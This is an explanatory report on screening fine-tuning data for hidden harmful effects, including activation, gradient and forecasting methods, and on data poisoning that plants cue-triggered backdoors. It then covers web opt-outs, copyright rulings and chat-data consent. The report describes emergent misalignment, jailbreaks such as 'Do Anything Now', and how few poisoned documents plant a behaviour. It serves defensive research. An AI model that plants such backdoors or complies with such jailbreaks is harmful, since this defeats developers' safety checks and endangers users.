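Developers usually learn what a fine-tuning dataset does to a model by training on it and testing the result. By then they have paid for the training, and the tests can miss bad behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. Finding the harmful examples before training would avoid both problems. The more successful methods estimate how an example would change a model, because reading the example often doesn't reveal that it is harmful.

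### Why reading the data is not enough

Content filters work when the harm is visible in the text. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and GPT-4o instructed to rate harm. Both flagged 76 to 99 percent of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice, but at most 2.2 percent of the examples in other datasets that also made a model misaligned.

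Those other datasets taught false facts. In a first experiment, the team had fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The model gave misaligned answers to 4 percent of unrelated questions after training on slightly wrong answers, and to over 60 percent after training on the most absurd ones.

A fact-checker would catch absurd arithmetic, so the team also tried subtler data. They took 12 recent news events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome and taught it a false one in two ways. One dataset asserted the false outcome, and the other described a world in which it had happened, including the consequences. The plain assertions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Measurements of the model's internal activations suggest why. Misalignment was generally worst when the model still represented the true version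 as true while stating the false one.

A fact-checker would flag both datasets but wouldn't show which would do more damage. It might also flag legitimate updates, because developers often teach models new facts that contradict old ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues worry that such updates could also cause misalignment, although their experiments used only false facts.

### Scoring examples by a model's internal response

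A second family of methods runs each example through the model and looks at the activations. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, use this approach to find harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. Their method needs access to the model's activations and 100 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses. Subtracting the average activations for the refusals from those for the compliant answers gives a compliance direction, *v*. A program picks the layer of the network where the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart and scores each training example there:

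score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

where h stands for the average activations over an answer. A high score means that the training answer is more compliant, in this internal sense, than what the model would have written. Generating an answer to every prompt would take too long, so the program estimates the second term from the activations at the end of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, the everyday instruction sets that Qi and colleagues had used, and removed the 20 percent with the highest scores. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

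| Model and data | Original model | Trained on all 10,000 | Trained on the remaining 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |

Filtering helped a lot, but the filtered model was less safe than the original in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test. The difference was at most 2 points for Llama 3 fine-tuned on Alpaca, and 47 points on DirectHarm4 for the same model fine-tuned on Dolly. The smaller dataset probably explains little of the improvement, because removing 20 percent of the data with GradSafe, an older method, left Llama 3.1 at 78.8 percent after fine-tuning on Dolly.

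The scores seem to predict which examples make a model less safe. When the team trained Llama 3.1 on only the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples, attacks succeeded 84.8 percent of the time. Training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples gave a rate of 3.3 percent, below the original model's. Llama Guard's ratings were much worse predictors. Training on the 1,000 examples it rated safest led to a success rate of 55.3 percent, higher than the 40.8 percent for those it rated most dangerous.

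This conflicts with Guo and colleagues' finding that the choice of harmless examples made little difference. The two teams ranked examples differently, so the compliance score may detect something the other measure missed. But the score doesn't isolate a few bad examples. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to the combined effect of the whole dataset, in which each example makes the model slightly more compliant. Removing the worst fifth leaves the rest of that effect. Removing much more would discard useful data, because high-scoring examples are often open-ended questions with long answers, which many customers want their model to handle.

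Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits such as dishonesty. A developer can automatically extract the direction for a trait from a written description of it. To screen data, the developer measures how much further each training answer lies along that direction than the model's normal output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a way to catch examples that ordinary content filters miss. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that, in the original work, a dataset's position along these vectors correlated strongly with the later change in the model.

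The false-fact datasets were a harder test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured them on eight persona vectors, and both versions scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. But the two versions scored about the same, although one caused more misalignment. The scores distinguished false data from true data but did not indicate how much harm the false data would do. A developer also has to decide in advance which traits to look for.

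Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict how training on a whole dataset will change a model. They average the activations that the dataset's examples produce, add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and see how the answers change. This took about 20 percent of the processor time of fine-tuning. They tested the method on datasets that, like those used to study subliminal learning, shift a model's preferences without mentioning the subject of those preferences. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing in these datasets, partly because people and language models had already screened them.

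The predictions varied in accuracy. One dataset raised the rate at which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named the panda as its favourite animal from 13.4 to 30.0 percent, and the method predicted 25.8. Another raised the rate for Ronald Reagan as favourite leader from 9.4 to 98.4 percent, but the method predicted only 22.0. For New York City, the method predicted a rise from 75.8 to 83.0 percent, but the rate fell to 3.4. The team also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, but a developer can't pick the best one without knowing the outcome.

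### Comparing gradients

Gradient attribution asks more directly what training on an example would do. A training step subtracts a small multiple η of an example's gradient ∇L from the model's parameters, which lowers the prediction error on that example. The same step also changes the model's error on any other text, including a harmful answer, by approximately

−η ∇L(example) · ∇L(harmful answer).

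If the dot product of the training example's gradient and the harmful answer's gradient is positive, a small training step on the example lowers the model's error on the harmful answer and makes the model more likely to write it. This can happen even if the example and the answer have no subject or words in common. To make this comparison, the developer needs a collection of harmful answers and a model whose gradients they can compute.

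A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so computing and storing one for every example takes a lot of computation and storage. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of the network. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

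The first experiment tested whether gradients can trace emergent misalignment back to the insecure code that causes it. It used two models already fine-tuned on insecure code, and compared the gradients of their misaligned answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programming examples. When one example of each kind was picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4 percent for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50 percent. Because the answers came from models that were already misaligned, the test shows that the connection exists, but not that a developer could have found it before training.

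In their second experiment, the team did look for harmful examples before training. They compared the gradients of the Tulu 3 examples with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from an existing safety dataset, then removed the 20 percent that were most similar. They call the result SafeTulu. The table shows how often GCG, the automated jailbreak described earlier, succeeded against models trained on different versions of the dataset. The middle column is for a version from which a language model removed the 20 percent of examples it judged least safe on Maini and colleagues' scale.

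| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Filtered by a language model | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Reddy and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 22 percent, but that is relative to the starting rate; the largest drop is about 11 percentage points. The figures are averages over three training runs. Scores for ordinary abilities and over-refusal mostly stayed close to those of models trained on unfiltered data. The gradients came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so a developer may be able to use little compute to screen data for a larger model from another family. However, more than a third of attacks still succeeded against the Qwen model trained on filtered data.

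The removed examples included many failed attempts to run code, simple programming tasks and arithmetic problems told as stories. One possible explanation is that direct answers to direct requests teach a model to comply immediately. The team stresses that it hasn't tested whether any of these features cause the loss of safety, so a developer who removes these examples is relying on a score that nobody can yet explain.

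Xiao and Aranguri compared gradients with activations as ways to trace an accidental fault to its training data. After preference training, Olmo 2 sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless condition, such as a word limit. An automatic grader had preferred a compliant answer to a refusal in some of the 378,341 training pairs. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by their likely contribution to the fault, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. When trained on all the pairs, the model gave harmful answers to these prompts 7.6 percent of the time.

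| Pairs removed | At random | By gradients | By a language model rating toxicity | By activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Cost of ranking all pairs | none | $320 | $500 | $30 |

Removing random pairs gave results from 6.7 to 8.2 percent, so a one-point difference between methods could be chance, but the advantage in cost is clearer. The toxicity rating did well here because the harm was visible in the text. Still, the activation and gradient methods needed examples of the bad behaviour from the trained model, so they could help only with the next training run.

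### Forecasting misalignment

A forecaster tries to predict from the data whether a particular problem will appear. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built AlignmentForecastBench to measure how well this works. It has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question asks for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one of these failures. The team determined the right answers by training the models and comparing their choices on 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after training.

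Leading language models did badly when asked directly for forecasts. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the 17 models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

The best forecaster scored 0.801. It combines four inputs: how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments, how strongly the data encourage it, how strongly they encourage misbehaviour of any kind, and how often the model shows the failure before training. A language model searches the dataset and rates the second and third inputs, and a simple statistical formula turns all four into a probability. The team tested the forecaster on datasets and stronger models that were not used to fit it. On a test set with equal numbers of positive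 and negative cases, it was right 69.7 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to help decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not to approve one without testing the trained model. The forecaster doesn't need the model's parameters, so it can be used on commercial models, but fitting the formula first requires enough fine-tuning experiments.

The team then used the forecasts to curate data. They gave a classifier the forecasts and the reasons for them, and it removed suspicious examples from a set of 1,000 taken from UltraChat, an existing fine-tuning dataset. They trained four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice tests, these models had the smallest increase in misalignment, or tied for the smallest, when compared with models trained on the full data or on data filtered without forecasts. Results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at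 random, so it is doubtful that the selection was responsible. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering by forecasts lowered the increase in misalignment from 0.13 to 0.09, but the margins of error overlapped. Chen and colleagues conclude that forecasts can't yet reliably guide data curation.

### Why the source of the data matters

Harmful examples are hardest to find when someone has hidden them on purpose. Data poisoning means adding text to a training set to teach the model a behaviour, often one that appears only after a secret cue. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

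Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour at every size. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

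The planted behaviours were narrow. Models learned to produce nonsense or switch language in pretraining, and to comply with harmful requests in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also didn't establish how many documents it would take to plant a more complex behaviour, or what would happen in models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

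Still, a developer can't rely on the size of a corpus for protection. A filter that removed most of the 250 documents might have prevented the attack, since 100 were too few to plant the nonsense behaviour, but an attacker who expects a filter can add more. The developer can also check provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from and on what terms it may be used. This can show that a batch came from a site anyone can edit or from a contractor whose other work was faulty, even if the text looks normal.

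Xiao and Aranguri's experiment shows how useful such a record can be. Twenty language models had written the answers in Olmo 2's preference data, and the dataset recorded which model wrote each one. Four of them were heavily overrepresented among the preferred answers in the most suspicious pairs. Removing every pair in which one of those four wrote the preferred answer cut harmful responses from 7.6 to 1.2 percent, more than removing any selection of individual pairs did. The researchers still needed attribution to identify the four models, but the record let them remove harmful examples that the ranking had missed.

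Provenance also has limits, because a reliable source can supply data with unexpected effects and much web text has no known author. Records are also useful after training, when a developer wants to audit a model that somebody else has fine-tuned. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's on a list of possible tasks, to find tasks where the data may have planted biased content. The auditor therefore needs to know which model was the original and have access to it. Knowing which tasks the fine-tuning covered also helps, because the method can mistake ordinary effects of training for poisoning. In tests where the list omitted the poisoned task, the audit missed most of the poisoned models.

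## Can people keep their text and images out of training data?

A record of where data came from also matters to the people who created the data, because developers can't respect their wishes without knowing whose work is in a dataset. People who publish on the web can ask AI developers not to use their work, and a growing number of sites do. But developers can easily miss these requests, the law only sometimes requires them to comply, and a request does little about copies that already exist.

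### From a web page to a model

When a photographer posts a picture and a paragraph about it on her website, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, may copy both. Some crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, belong to AI companies. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Dataset builders extract text from the archive, remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and publish the result as a corpus. RefinedWeb, Dolma and C4, whose word-list filter removed so much dialect text, all came from Common Crawl. Developers then download a corpus and train models on it.

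The photographer's refusal can fail at every step. It affects only crawlers that visit after she posts it, so the archive keeps any page it saved earlier. A dataset builder who extracts the paragraph may not collect the terms of use, which are on another page of her site. A developer who downloads the corpus never visits her site, so blocking the developer's crawler makes no difference. Somebody may also have copied her paragraph to a site that has no such refusal.

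### robots.txt, terms of service and newer signals

The most common signal is robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from the whole site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The format dates from the 1990s, before anyone trained chatbots on the web. It identifies crawlers by name and pages by address, but it can't specify how a page may be used. An owner who wants to allow search engines but block AI training has to list every AI company's crawler by name and keep the list up to date. An asterisk in place of the name covers every crawler without a rule of its own, including search engines and archives. Some crawlers also collect pages for several purposes at once, so a site that blocks training may become harder to find. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, such crawlers make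 more than a third of classified crawler requests.

Nothing in the file physically stops a crawler. Major search engines obey it, but publishers have accused several AI developers of ignoring it.

Terms of service can express much more, because they are written in ordinary language. A site can allow academic research and forbid commercial training, or allow any use that credits the author. The terms may also give the site grounds for a legal claim. However, most crawlers don't process them.

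Newer signals try to specify the use, such as AI training, in a machine-readable format. Content Signals, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, add a line such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is working on a common vocabulary for these preferences. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has only two labels, so a site that accepts search but not training would state "train-ai=n, search=y".

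The draft defines AI training as using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Under its rules, a missing label means the preference is unknown, which is neither permission nor refusal. If two statements about the same work conflict, the more restrictive one applies, but a separate contract can override both. Neither label covers an assistant that fetches a page and summarises it for a user.

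Keller and Thomson state that anyone who receives a preference can choose whether to follow it. Progress has also been slow. The working group was aiming for a proposed standard in August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, but that month's draft still has a warning that it doesn't reflect consensus.

### How quickly refusals grew

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of these signals over time. It examined about 14,000 web domains from the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Nearly 4,000 were the largest sources of text for each corpus, and the other 10,000 were a random sample of domains found in all three. The team used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover each site's robots.txt and terms for every month from January 2016 to April 2024.

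A token counted as restricted if it came from a site whose robots.txt fully blocked at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All three corpora | about 1% | 5 to 7% |
| Their largest domains | under 3% | 20 to 33% |
| News sites among the largest domains | 3% | nearly 45% |

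The increase began in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could use to block AI training. A single developer would lose less than the table suggests, because the table includes sites that blocked only one organisation. C4's largest domains blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of their tokens and Meta's from 4.1 percent. Site owners probably knew about OpenAI but not the other companies' crawlers, since it seems unlikely that many objected only to OpenAI. Some also used the wrong names. About 4.5 percent of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said it didn't own, but didn't block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

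Terms of service restricted crawling or AI use for about 45 percent of the tokens in C4, compared with roughly 5 percent for robots.txt. A crawler that fully complied with robots.txt would therefore still collect a great deal of text from sites whose terms forbade it. However, some of those terms were broad bans on automated copying that had nothing to do with AI, so the 45 percent does not measure how many owners object to training.

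### Newer counts, and who makes the choice

Popular websites have continued to restrict crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 9.5 percent of the sites it examined blocked CCBot, while 4.0 percent blocked Google's search crawler. Some newspapers, including *The Times*, *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*, blocked the other popular AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's because they had licensing agreements with the company.

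Ordinary sites opt out of AI training much less often than popular ones. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites from Common Crawl's lists (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). The share that opted out ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of the most popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Almost all refusals used robots.txt or Content Signals. Fewer than one site in a thousand explicitly refused AI training or data mining in its terms of service, which suggests that mainly large sites use such terms.

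These rates are probably too low, because Common Crawl obeys robots.txt and its lists leave out many of the sites that block it. Lawenda checked this against a random sample of all registered Slovak domains. In that sample, 4.30 percent of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94 percent of those on Common Crawl's list.

Lawenda also compared the files with templates from companies that run websites for others, to find out who had written each refusal. In the Czech Republic, 78 percent of all opt-outs came from one template by Shoptet, a platform for online shops, which forbids AI training unless the shop owner changes the setting. The line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026, so a single software update seems to have created most of the country's opt-outs.

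Default settings had a very large effect everywhere. On platforms that opted sites out by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites were opted out, compared with at most 2.1 percent on platforms where owners had to opt out themselves. Customers of different platforms may have different views, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap.

A Czech shop's refusal may therefore be weak evidence of what its owner wants, since the owner may never have seen the setting. The same is true of the many sites without a refusal. Consent should be informed and specific, and neither a default opt-out nor silence shows that anyone made a decision. The default opt-out at least protects owners who would have objected had they known, but it may also keep a shop's products out of future models when the owner would have wanted the publicity.

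### Refusals that image collection missed

Owners can refuse the use of their images in more places than they can for text, but the refusal can also get lost in more ways. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. CommonPool contains only links to the images, which its creators extracted from Common Crawl's archive, so anyone who wants to train on it has to download each image again from the website that hosts it.

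The researchers examined random subsets of images with English captions. In the larger one, about 2.6 percent of the 47.7 million images they could download had a copyright notice in the caption, the picture or the file's metadata. Extrapolated to the whole dataset, that is about 122 million images. A copyright notice makes it hard to claim ignorance of the owner's rights, though it isn't quite a refusal of AI training. The three kinds of notice rarely appeared together, so a program that checks for only one kind would miss most notices.

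Watermarks were more common. The team checked 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or 11 percent. The best of four automatic detectors found 59 percent of these watermarks, and about half of the images it flagged had none. A developer would have no reliable way to exclude watermarked images at this scale.

Lee and colleagues then read the terms of service of the 50 domains that hosted the most images in the smaller subset. About 60 percent of the images from those 50 came from domains that prohibit scraping, or automated bulk downloading. Many of the other images came from companies that store files for other websites, and these companies' terms are little evidence of what the photographer wanted. The relevant terms are on the page where the image appeared, but CommonPool doesn't record that page's address.

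The robots.txt files also contained many refusals. Hosts that completely blocked GPTBot supplied about 538,000 of the 2.1 million images from these domains. But the usual download program doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't apply to it. Hosts that completely blocked CCBot supplied about 314,000 images, although Common Crawl obeys robots.txt. Lee and colleagues suspect that these sites added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages, and that CommonPool still directs downloaders to sites that have since withdrawn permission.

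That is probably part of the explanation, but some servers may also have blocked CCBot all along. Common Crawl visits the page that displays a picture, while the researchers checked the robots.txt of the server that stores it, and the two often belong to different companies. A server that blocks CCBot could therefore still have its pictures in the dataset through a page on someone else's site.

### European law

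In the EU, a refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including companies, to copy works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) if they have lawful access to them. This permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate way, such as by machine-readable means for online content. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy to identify and respect these reservations.

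The law is less clear on what counts as a reservation. According to Lawenda, German law requires a machine-readable form, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law doesn't require any particular form. A court in Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. By that reasoning, a site that blocks only GPTBot might not have reserved its rights at all. Courts also haven't settled whether a platform's default setting counts as the rightholder's decision, a question that affects most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs.

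Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon answer part of this question. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit association that published links to 5.85 billion captioned images. As dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* explains, LAION had to download the pictures to check that they matched their descriptions. The lower courts held that the data-mining rules allowed the downloads. The Federal Court heard the case in September 2026, and its ruling is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

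That case concerned making a dataset, and courts may treat training a model on one differently. In July 2026, a Munich court ruled against Suno, whose model generates songs, for training on works represented by the German music rights society GEMA. The court refused to apply the data-mining exception, partly because Suno had copied whole songs rather than information about them, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. Suno plans to appeal. If higher courts adopt this reasoning, developers would need permission even from people who never opted out. In *Like Company v Google Ireland*, the EU's Court of Justice is considering whether training a language model involves copying and whether Article 4 applies to it.

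The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks for the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, but not for individual works. The summary helps a newspaper find out whether a developer scraped its site, but it doesn't help a blogger on a small domain.

Privacy law protects people described in a text as well as its authors. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that this can cover AI training, depending on the circumstances. People have a right to object to processing on this basis, but someone mentioned in a stranger's forum post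 is unlikely to do so, because they would first have to know that the post exists and that a developer has collected it.

### American law

The United States has no statutory opt-out from AI training. A developer who copies protected work without permission usually relies on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. They consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. They give much weight to whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose.

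Two federal judges in California ruled for AI developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before fees, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The settlement therefore compensated authors for the piracy but gives them no general right to refuse training.

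In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but only because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that training on copyrighted books without payment will often be illegal.

The first appeals court to decide a case about AI training ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license its material, so ROSS went to another company for training data based on Westlaw's case summaries, as Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) recounts. In September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. But the judges distinguished the ROSS tool, which only retrieved passages from court decisions, from models that generate new text.

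A larger case, brought by news publishers and others against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still undecided in early November 2026. OpenAI has asked the court to rule that pretraining on news articles is fair use. It also argues that ChatGPT's browsing tool had an implied licence to read sites that hadn't opted out. If the court accepts the second argument, not opting out would count as permission for that tool. The IETF draft treats an unstated preference as unknown, and Longpre and colleagues likewise don't treat a missing restriction as consent.

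### Does public text need consent?

Developers and their supporters compare training to reading. A person can read a thousand detective novels from a library and write another without asking the authors, because copyright protects particular wording, not facts, styles or ideas. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, CCIA, makes the legal case for free use. Supporters also argue that getting permission is impractical. O'Brien and colleagues' training corpus had more than 400 million documents, and nobody could find and ask all of their authors. If training required permission, only the richest companies might be able to afford it, and university researchers and archives would lose access.

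Critics reply that the comparison ignores scale and purpose. A reader who learns from detective novels can write perhaps one book a year, while a model can produce thousands in a day and compete with the authors it learned from. Publishing a work for people to read also doesn't give permission to train on it. Some models can reproduce material they were trained on, and the Munich court decided that a song stored in a model is a copy if a simple prompt can retrieve it. The comparison with learning is fairly convincing when a model picks up grammar or widely known facts, but much less so when it can reproduce a song.

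Attribution is another concern. A search engine sends readers to the author's site, where they may buy a book or see an advertisement. A model's answer usually can't be traced to the documents that shaped it, so the author loses the credit and the visitor. An assistant that looks up a page can link to it, but that link doesn't credit authors whose text the model learned from in training.

Much of the legal dispute about payment concerns whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. The Third Circuit counted it because a market for licensing such summaries as training data was developing. The two California judges had refused to count it, as Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains. Chhabria considered the argument circular. Every unpaid use costs the owner a possible fee, so counting that fee as harm assumes the owner was entitled to charge it, which is the point in dispute. The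 Third Circuit didn't address this objection, but it had already found ROSS's use barely transformative.

Even if authors have a right to payment, it may not help most of them. Newspapers with valuable archives can negotiate, and copyright holders of eligible pirated books could claim a share of Anthropic's settlement. Someone who answered a few questions on a programming forum has no realistic way to do either.

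Lee and colleagues favour opt-in consent because many people don't know that anyone is collecting their work. Given how few owners in Lawenda's figures switch on a refusal, probably few would switch on a permission either, and an opt-in rule would then remove most of the web from training data. An opt-out rule treats millions of people who have never considered the question as though they had agreed. Neither rule would reveal what most people want, but a platform could ask its users directly when they create a site, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since 2025. The section "When do consent and safety conflict?" covers how refusals under any rule affect a model's usefulness and safety.

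### Why withdrawal after training is hard

People who change their minds after publishing a web page can delete it, but that doesn't delete it from Common Crawl's archive. Deleting it from the archive doesn't delete it from C4 or from the computers of everyone who has downloaded C4. Datasets that store links instead of images, such as CommonPool, are a partial exception, because if a photographer takes down her picture, later users can't download it. Lee and colleagues found that about 23 percent of the links in the subsets they examined no longer led to a usable image, though they didn't establish why.

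A trained model is harder to correct because it doesn't store each document in a separate place. Each training step adjusts the parameters produced by the earlier steps. If the photographer's paragraph was used at step 1,000, leaving it out would slightly alter the result of that step and therefore every step after it. Subtracting that step's change from the finished model would not produce the model you would get by training without her paragraph.

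The only exact way to remove a text's influence from a trained model is to train the model again without that text. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their largest Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million to train, and no developer would spend that much on each request. Developers can instead collect requests and apply them to the next model, if their records show where each document came from.

Developers can also train a finished model to stop reproducing a text, or block the text in its answers. This may be enough for an author who mainly worries that the model will recite her work. But it is a weaker form of withdrawal, because the text's other effects on the model remain and fine-tuning can undo such safeguards. The model may also have learned the same facts from reviews, quotations or copies on other sites. GRAM, the method that confines a sensitive subject to a removable group of neurons,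 avoids some of these problems, but developers have to choose the subjects before training starts, when they can't know which of millions of authors will later change their minds.

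## What do users agree to when their conversations are used for training?

Unlike most people who publish web pages, chatbot users accept a developer's terms before they type anything, so the developer could ask them for permission. The largest companies instead train on consumers' conversations by default, and turning the setting off doesn't keep every conversation out of training. Anthropic and OpenAI justify the practice partly by citing benefits for safety.

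### What real conversations add

People who write safety examples have to guess how others will misuse a model. Real users copy jailbreaks from social media, write about their own crises and ask harmless questions in alarming words. A classifier trained only on invented examples may handle these messages badly.

Much of the public evidence comes from two datasets of about a million real conversations each, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023). Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over users' messages in these and several older datasets. It flagged 6.05 percent of messages in WildChat and 3.08 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but at most 0.01 percent of the prompts in Alpaca, which a language model wrote, and Dolly, which experts wrote.

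The WildChat figure may be higher than is typical for chatbots. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the service was free and needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test its limits. About 89 percent of the flagged messages were sexual, so the dataset is much less useful for studying other harms.

Developers can use such data to learn which attacks people try and how often they work. Zhao and colleagues found seven popular jailbreak prompts in WildChat, and many jailbreaks were exact copies of text circulating online. One, called "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times and drew a toxic answer 16 percent of the time, while a rarer one succeeded 71 percent of the time. Jiang, Rao and colleagues later collected jailbreak tactics from both datasets and used language models to combine them into examples for WildJailbreak.

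Real messages can also expose a classifier's mistakes. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 8.12 percent of users' messages in WildChat, but only 3.73 percent were flagged by both classifiers. When Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier had missed many toxic messages.

There is less evidence that training on real conversations makes a system safer. The LMSYS team fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to act as a moderator, and tested it on toxic messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's classifier had missed. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1, close to GPT-4's 0.71. The team didn't compare it with a moderator trained on invented messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether real messages work better.

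The public datasets also contain little about people in distress. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, only 863 were about self-harm. A company with hundreds of millions of users has many more such cases, so it is plausible that training on its own chats would improve its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim this, but they give no figures to support it.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

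Anthropic used to train its models on consumer chats only with permission, for example when someone rated an answer (Axios, *What Anthropic's AI knows about you*, 2024). In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company announced a setting that lets it train on new and resumed chats unless the user turns it off. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code. It doesn't apply to businesses, governments, schools or developers who use Claude under commercial terms. If users leave the setting on, Anthropic can keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

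Anthropic says the data will make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. These two goals often conflict, so achieving both would be valuable. The company also expects the data to improve coding, analysis and reasoning. One setting covers all these purposes, so a user can't allow training for safety alone.

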